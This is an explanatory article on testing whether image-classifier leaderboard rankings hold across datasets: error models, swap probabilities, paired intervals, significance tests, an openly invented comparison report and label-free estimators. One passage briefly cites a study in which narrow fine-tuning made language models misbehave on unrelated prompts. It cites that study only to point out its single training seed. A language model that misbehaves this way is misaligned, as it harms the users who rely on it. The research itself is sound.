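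The last row of the table involves more than accuracy. In the London eye screening, for instance, the best system depends on how the service weighs a missed case against an unnecessary human check, so two services could agree on every number in the comparison and still choose different systems.

Leaderboards are useful in practice because someone with a deadline can't test every available model, and a highly ranked one is often the best first guess. Oh accepts this and objects only when people treat a better average as proof that a model is better in general. Even on Fang and colleagues' practical tasks, a model near the top of the ImageNet ranking would usually have been a better choice than one picked at random.

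Leaderboard rank is least reliable as a guide to deployment among the top models, where scores are close and people pay the most attention to rank. For instance, a leaderboard based on the training hospitals in Miller and colleagues' tissue data would have shown a tie between models that performed very differently at a new hospital.

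## How to test and report a ranking across datasets

Two architectures may change places from one dataset to another because each suits a different kind of image. But the swap may also come from an unlucky training run or a small test set, in which case it is no help in choosing an architecture for similar images later. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator can write each score as a sum:

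score = overall mean + model effect + dataset effect + interaction + error

The model effect is how far a model's average lies above or below the overall mean, and the dataset effect is the same for a dataset. Suppose the overall mean is 75%, a model is 2 points better than average, and a dataset is 10 points harder than average. The first three parts then add up to a predicted score of 67%. If the model scores 64%, the interaction and the error together account for the 3-point shortfall. Averaging over more and more training runs and test images from the same source would shrink the error toward zero, leaving only the interaction.

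### Separating the interaction from the error

An evaluator can't tell from a single score how much of the 3 points is error. If the evaluator trains the same architecture on the same dataset with several random seeds, the spread of the scores shows how much of the error comes from the training run. Averaging the scores reduces that part of the error. The ResNet-50s that D'Amour and colleagues trained had scores with a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images, so the average of five such scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points (2.4/√5).

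More training runs don't make up for a small test set, because all the trained copies of an architecture are tested on the same images. If the set happens to contain many images that are easy for one architecture, every copy of that architecture scores higher. For someone choosing between two finished models to download, only the error from sampling the test images matters.

Even large studies often lack repeated runs. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight language models on 13 datasets to study how narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. They trained each combination once, with a single seed. They sampled ten answers to each free-form prompt, but that only measures how much one trained model's answers vary. If a model reacts unusually to one dataset, readers can't tell whether another training run would give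 the same result.

### The chance that two models swap places

The size of the interaction determines how often a ranking will fail on a new dataset. Suppose model A's true average over many datasets is d points higher than model B's. On a new dataset, A's true lead is

lead = d + (A's interaction − B's interaction)

Assume that the two interactions are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Their difference is then normal with variance s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is √2 × s. B is ahead when the lead is below zero, which has the probability

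P(swap) = Φ(−d / (√2 × s))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With a lead of 2 points, the chance is about 32% if s is 3 points and 8% if s is 1 point. The table gives the chance for other values:

| Average lead d (points) | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 41% | 44% |
| 2 | 8% | 32% | 39% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 12% | 24% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 1% | 8% |

These figures compare the order on one new dataset with the average order. The order is more likely to differ between two new datasets. If p is the chance of a swap on one dataset, the chance that the two orders differ is 2p(1 − p), or about 43% for a 2-point lead with s = 3.

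Observed scores swap order more often than true scores because they also contain error. If each score's error has standard deviation e, the chance of an observed swap is Φ(−d / √(2(s² + e²))). With d = 2, s = 1 and e = 2, this chance is 26%, compared with 8% for the true scores.

The formula assumes that interactions are independent, but two ResNets probably do poorly on the same datasets. If their interactions have a correlation of 0.5, the 32% falls to about 25%. An architecture that sometimes fails to train at all will have a few very large negative interactions, more than a normal distribution predicts. The formula also treats the new dataset as a random draw from the same population as the old ones, so an s estimated from web photographs may be much too small for tissue slides.

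### Intervals for two models on the same images

To find out whether a gap on one dataset is real, the evaluator should test both models on the same images and calculate an interval for the difference. Separate intervals for the two accuracies waste information, because most images are easy or hard for both models. Only the images on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. If A alone is right on b of n images and B alone on c, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

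√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose A gets 800 of 1,000 images right and B gets 780, with 50 images that only A gets right (b) and 30 that only B gets right (c). The gap is 2 points with a standard error of 0.89, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points and excludes zero. Ignoring the pairing would give an interval of 2 ± 3.6 points, which includes zero, so the result would be inconclusive.

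The formula assumes that the images are independent, but X-rays of the same patient are not, and neither are the 75 corrupted versions of each photograph in ImageNet-C. The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data and recalculates the gap each time. Each resample should keep all X-rays of a patient together, or all versions of a photograph. To compare architectures rather than two finished models, the evaluator should also resample the training runs.

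To establish that architectures A and B reverse their ranking, the evaluator needs to show that the gap between them, A's score minus B's, is clearly above zero on one dataset and clearly below zero on another. A clear lead for A on the first dataset and a narrow, uncertain deficit on the second are not enough. Showing that the two gaps differ is not enough either, since A could lead by 8 points on one dataset and by 2 on the other.

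### Significance tests across datasets

Statistical tests can also combine the results from many datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two models, A and B. The test ranks the datasets by the size of the gap between the two models' scores, ignoring which model was ahead. It then adds up the ranks of the datasets where A won and compares that total with the total for B. If neither model were better, each gap would be equally likely to favor either one, so the chance that all n datasets favor the same model would be 2/2ⁿ, or 6.25% for five datasets. With fewer than six datasets, the test therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level even if A wins on every dataset.

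For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the models on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. A follow-up test then looks for the pairs that differ. One common choice, the Nemenyi test, requires the average ranks of two models to differ by at least

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where k is the number of models, N is the number of datasets, and q depends on k. For three models and four datasets, q is 2.34 and the critical difference is 1.66 ranks, which is most of the distance between first and third place. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* offers more powerful procedures for comparing every pair of models, with p-values adjusted for the number of comparisons.

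These tests check whether one model tends to do better across datasets, not whether the order is stable. If A beats B on 15 of 20 datasets, a simple test that counts wins gives a p-value of about 0.04, so A is significantly better even though B is ahead on a quarter of the datasets. A non-significant result does not prove that the models are equal, particularly with few datasets.

The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gap on a new dataset, which is what a user cares about. An evaluator might decide beforehand that gaps of less than one point don't matter. Under the interaction model with d = 2 and s = 3, A then has a 59% chance of leading by at least one point, B has a 24% chance, and the chance of a practical tie is 17%. A user can weigh these figures against the costs of A and B.

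### A model report for three architectures

The following invented report compares architectures A, B and C on four datasets. The evaluator trained each architecture five times on each dataset, then tested it on clean images and on images altered with the same set of blurs and noises. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then on altered images. The margin is half the width of the 95% interval and is about the same for all three architectures.

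| Dataset | A: clean / shifted (%) | B: clean / shifted (%) | C: clean / shifted (%) | Margin: clean / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 88 / 76 | 84 / 69 | 85 / 72 | ±1.0 / ±1.3 |
| Traffic signs | 97 / 86 | 96 / 82 | 97 / 87 | ±0.6 / ±1.3 |
| X-rays | 81 / 63 | 80 / 70 | 80 / 67 | ±2.4 / ±3.0 |
| Tissue slides | 87 / 73 | 86 / 69 | 86 / 70 | ±1.4 / ±1.8 |
| Average | 88.3 / 74.5 | 86.5 / 72.5 | 87.0 / 74.0 | |

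Reporting clean and shifted accuracy side by side lets readers see why the ranking changes. On clean X-rays, A is as accurate as the others, but it loses 18 points under blur and noise while B loses 10. A's poor result on the shifted X-rays therefore comes from low robustness rather than low general accuracy.

The interaction model expresses the same result differently. The average shifted accuracy on X-rays is 7 points below the overall mean, so A, which averages 74.5%, would score 67.5% there with no interaction or error. It scores 63%, so its interaction on X-rays is −4.5 points, including any error. B's is +4.5 and C's is zero.

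The report should also give the gap in shifted accuracy for every pair of architectures. The margins come from paired comparisons that also allow for the variation between training runs:

| Dataset | A − B | A − C | B − C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | +7 | +4 | −3 | ±1.5 |
| Traffic signs | +4 | −1 | −5 | ±1.5 |
| X-rays | −7 | −4 | +3 | ±3.5 |
| Tissue slides | +4 | +3 | −1 | ±2.0 |

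The order of A and B clearly reverses, since A scores higher than B on three datasets and lower on X-rays, each time by more than the margin. The order of A and C also seems to reverse between photographs and X-rays. B and C switch order too, but C trails B on X-rays by an amount within the margin, so the switch may be due to chance.

With 12 gaps in the table, one or two could pass the 95% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, widens all the margins, here by about 46%. The margin on X-rays grows to 5.1 points, so the reversal between A and C is no longer established, but the reversal between A and B still is.

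The Friedman test does not detect this reversal. A and C both have an average rank of 1.75 and B has an average rank of 2.5, which gives a p-value of 0.65. A reader might conclude that the architectures perform about equally well, although A and B differ by 7 points on both photographs and X-rays.

A third table summarizes how stable each architecture's position is:

| Measure of shifted performance | A | B | C |
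|---|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest rank on a single dataset | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| Rank by average, all datasets | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Without photographs | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Without traffic signs | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Without X-rays | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Without tissue slides | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest accuracy on any dataset (%) | 63 | 69 | 67 |
| Largest shortfall from the best architecture (points) | 7 | 7 | 4 |

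For each of the four "without" rows, the evaluator drops one dataset and recalculates the averages. A loses first place to C in two of the four cases, so its overall win depends on which datasets the evaluator included. B is last in every case even though it is the best choice for X-rays. This check can show that a ranking by average is fragile, but not which architecture is best for a particular domain.

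The last two rows measure the worst case in different ways. B has the highest minimum accuracy, but the minimum depends heavily on which dataset is hardest for all the architectures. The shortfall is how far an architecture falls behind the best one on the same dataset. By this measure, C is the safest choice when the domain is not yet known, because it is never more than 4 points behind.

Finally, the report should give the training details, including the exact version and size of each network, the pretraining data, the loss, the optimizer and the augmentation, since any of them could have caused a reversal. It should also state how many settings could be tried for each architecture, which images were used to decide when to stop training, and how the software decoded and resized the images. For shifted images, it should give the type and severity of every change and whether corruption came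 before or after resizing.

### Four datasets or all datasets

The report doesn't establish how far its averages apply beyond the four datasets. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), makes a similar distinction for language models. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. In NIST's summary, *New Report*, an example with 22 language models shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

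The same thing happens with datasets in the invented report. A's average lead over B is 2 points. If the claim is only about these four datasets, the margins in the table combine to ±1.1 points, so the lead is real. If the four datasets are a sample from a wider population, the margin depends on how much the gap varies from one dataset to another. The gaps are +7, +4, −7 and +4, with a standard deviation of 6.2. With only four datasets, that gives a 95% margin of ±9.8 points, so the evaluator can't say which architecture is better on average.

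These gaps also give an estimate of s. Their variance is 38, of which error accounts for about 1.4, so s² = (38 − 1.4)/2 and s is about 4.3 points. The formula then gives a 37% chance that B beats A on a new dataset. This figure is very rough because, with only four gaps, the true standard deviation of the gaps could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 23 points. Adding datasets would improve the estimate much more than adding test images to the existing datasets.

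Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate all such effects together. "Mixed" means that the model treats some effects as fixed and others, such as the difficulty of each question, as random draws from a population. The method often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn et al., 2025) uses a collection of image tasks to demonstrate related bootstrap and Bayesian methods for estimating the uncertainty of a combined score.

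Most official guidance is about language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends a power analysis to check that a test has enough items, but does not cover how to interpret results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft from November 2026, is about how much AI helps people with a task.

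A newer NIST program is more relevant to choosing a classifier. It tests models on datasets that their developers can't see, and one of its three initial tests covers events in videos. According to NIST's road map (July 2026), the published results will include the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each model. In its FAQ, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns that results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". The program launched with results from just one model, so it can't yet show how rankings vary.

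### Stability checks in published rankings

Some researchers already report how stable their rankings are. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) ranked models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. They used 15 ways of combining scores and different selections of datasets, then reported how much each model's rank varied. For the task of grouping French texts by topic, two models with eight billion weights ranked highest, and their ranks changed little when the scoring method or the selection of datasets changed.

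To avoid counting near-duplicates several times, they put two datasets in the same group if models' scores on them had a correlation above 0.9, and each selection took one dataset from every group. The four French datasets formed only two groups, and the nine English ones formed four. The same problem arises in image classification with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or with several sets of web photographs, so a ranking that holds across five such datasets has held in fewer than five independent tests.

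The same researchers went on to measure how much evidence lies behind a claim of stability. In *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (2026), they point out that a model can rank first under every scoring method when there is only one dataset, which is no evidence of stability. Their evidence score is

¼ × (availability + diversity + S + D)

Availability is the number of datasets divided by five, capped at 1. Diversity is the number of groups divided by the number of datasets. S is 1 if the evaluator can test different scoring methods and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the evaluator can test different selections of datasets and 0 otherwise.

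The score can give independent datasets a lower value even though they are better evidence, which matters for comparisons across domains. Four datasets in two groups get ¼ × (0.8 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or 0.83. Four completely independent datasets get only ¼ × (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0), or 0.70, because no dataset has a near-duplicate to replace it, so D is 0. Leaving out one dataset at a time avoids this problem because it doesn't require duplicates.

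This second paper also groups datasets by the size of their correlation, ignoring its sign. In the invented report, the shifted scores on photographs and X-rays have a correlation of exactly −1, so the method would treat them as redundant even though the architectures rank in opposite orders on the two datasets. Correlations that negative may be rare among text datasets, but Tuggener and colleagues found clearly negative ones among image datasets. An evaluator who wants to find reversals should group only datasets with a strong positive correlation.

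### A small labeled sample from the target domain

Testing the candidates on images from the intended domain can avoid much of this uncertainty. Guerin, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Vision Backbone Efficient Selection for Image Classification in Low-Data Regimes*, with 1,322 pretrained networks and ten labeled training images per class. They left each network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its features. Their four datasets contained small object photographs, traffic signs, flowers and satellite images.

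After ten minutes of trying networks in random order on a single graphics processor, the best one found was already more accurate than nearly all of the three networks that a large benchmark study recommended for general use. After an hour, the best network found led the three by 7 to 22 points on traffic signs, 2.5 to 3 points on satellite images, and 0.1 to 2.5 points on flowers. These are typical results from 30 searches.

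The study measured ordinary accuracy, so the most accurate network may not be the most robust. Fully fine-tuning the networks could also change their order. But the large gains on traffic signs suggest that a generally recommended network can be a poor choice for a specific domain, and the search requires very few resources.

The number of labeled images needed for the test depends on how close the candidates are. Let q be the share of images on which exactly one of two models is right, and let δ be the true gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about

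n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ²

images. With q = 20% and a gap of 10 points, about 150 are enough. With q = 10% and a gap of 3 points, it takes about 860. A few hundred images can therefore rule out poor candidates, but they will rarely settle the order of the best two.

Choosing the model with the highest score also inflates the estimate of its accuracy. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On 200 images, the best of them will score about 85% on average, by luck. Real models make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller, but the evaluator should still test the chosen model again on images that were not used to choose it. These should come from different patients or locations, and preferably from a later date.

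### Tests of likely disturbances

A small sample may contain no foggy days or dirty lenses, so the evaluator should also test disturbances that are likely in the domain. People who work with the images can list the common ones and estimate how often and how severely they occur. The evaluator then applies these disturbances to the labeled images and weights the results by frequency. An equal average over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions would be unsuitable for microscope images, for example, because it gives snow as much weight as each type of blur.

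Real disturbances are better when the evaluator can get them. If a clinic scans the same slides with its old and new scanners, only the device changes, not the patients or labels. Rejected or repeated scans also provide realistic poor images, though clinics may have kept few of them. A rare but dangerous disturbance also needs its own result, because weighting by frequency would hide its effect in the average.

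NIST is developing a general method for such custom tests. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft of this method, in which an organization starts from its own goals and builds a series of tests around them. Unlike much of the other guidance, it explicitly covers statistical machine-learning models as well as language models.

### Estimates without labels or fine-tuning

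When labels are unavailable, some methods estimate accuracy from a model's behavior. The simplest uses the model's average confidence in its predictions, so a model that is 90% confident on average is estimated to be 90% accurate. This fails when a model stays confident while making more errors on unfamiliar images. In the *ODP-Bench* comparison, such methods also failed when spurious correlations were strong.

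A more elaborate approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on offensive tweets from 15 cities and reviews from 15 product categories. Large language models predicted the errors better than methods based on how much the texts differed from the training data.

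Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the differences in accuracy between domains to test when the estimated ranking is reliable. The ranking became more reliable as the true differences grew, and its reliability also depended on whether the second model flagged the right errors. The study used text classifiers and ranked domains for one model at a time, whereas a buyer needs to rank models for one domain. If the result carries over, label-free estimates are least reliable when two candidates are close, which is when a buyer most needs help.

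Transferability estimators save computing time instead of labels. They use a pretrained network's features on labeled images from the target domain to predict how well the network would do after fine-tuning. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, tested six of them on the field's standard benchmark, which has 11 networks, including ResNets, DenseNets, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. They compared the estimators with a fixed ranking used for every dataset, which started with ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 and ended with two small networks designed for phones.

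The table gives the agreement with the true order after fine-tuning for the fixed order and the three best estimators. The measure is a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the top networks:

| Dataset | Fixed order | LogME | NLEEP | H-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
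| Textures | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The fixed order had the highest agreement on five datasets and tied with H-Score on CIFAR-10. The estimators were also inconsistent. NLEEP ranked the networks well on pets, but its order on aircraft was almost entirely wrong. When Singh and colleagues removed the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, every estimator's agreement fell below 0.6 on all datasets except textures and pets. Much of the earlier agreement had come from ranking large ResNets above small ones, which is usually correct.

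The comparison somewhat favors the fixed order. Singh and colleagues say they based the order on size and on alternating between ResNets and DenseNets, but it places GoogLeNet above the much larger Inception-v3, so they may have drawn on results that were already known. An estimator that uses the target images should still do better than a list that doesn't.

Singh and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks include datasets on which different networks win. Such benchmarks would test the estimators better, but rankings would change more often in them than in practice, because their designers would have picked datasets on which the rankings differ.

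The success of the fixed order also doesn't justify using it for X-rays or satellite images, because the benchmark consists mostly of web photographs, where rankings are usually stable, and most of its networks are larger and smaller versions of the same designs. In the much more varied collection that Guerin and colleagues searched, trying the largest networks first worked worse than random order on nearly all the datasets. Alternating between networks with different pretraining data worked better than random order on three of the four datasets and about equally well on satellite images.
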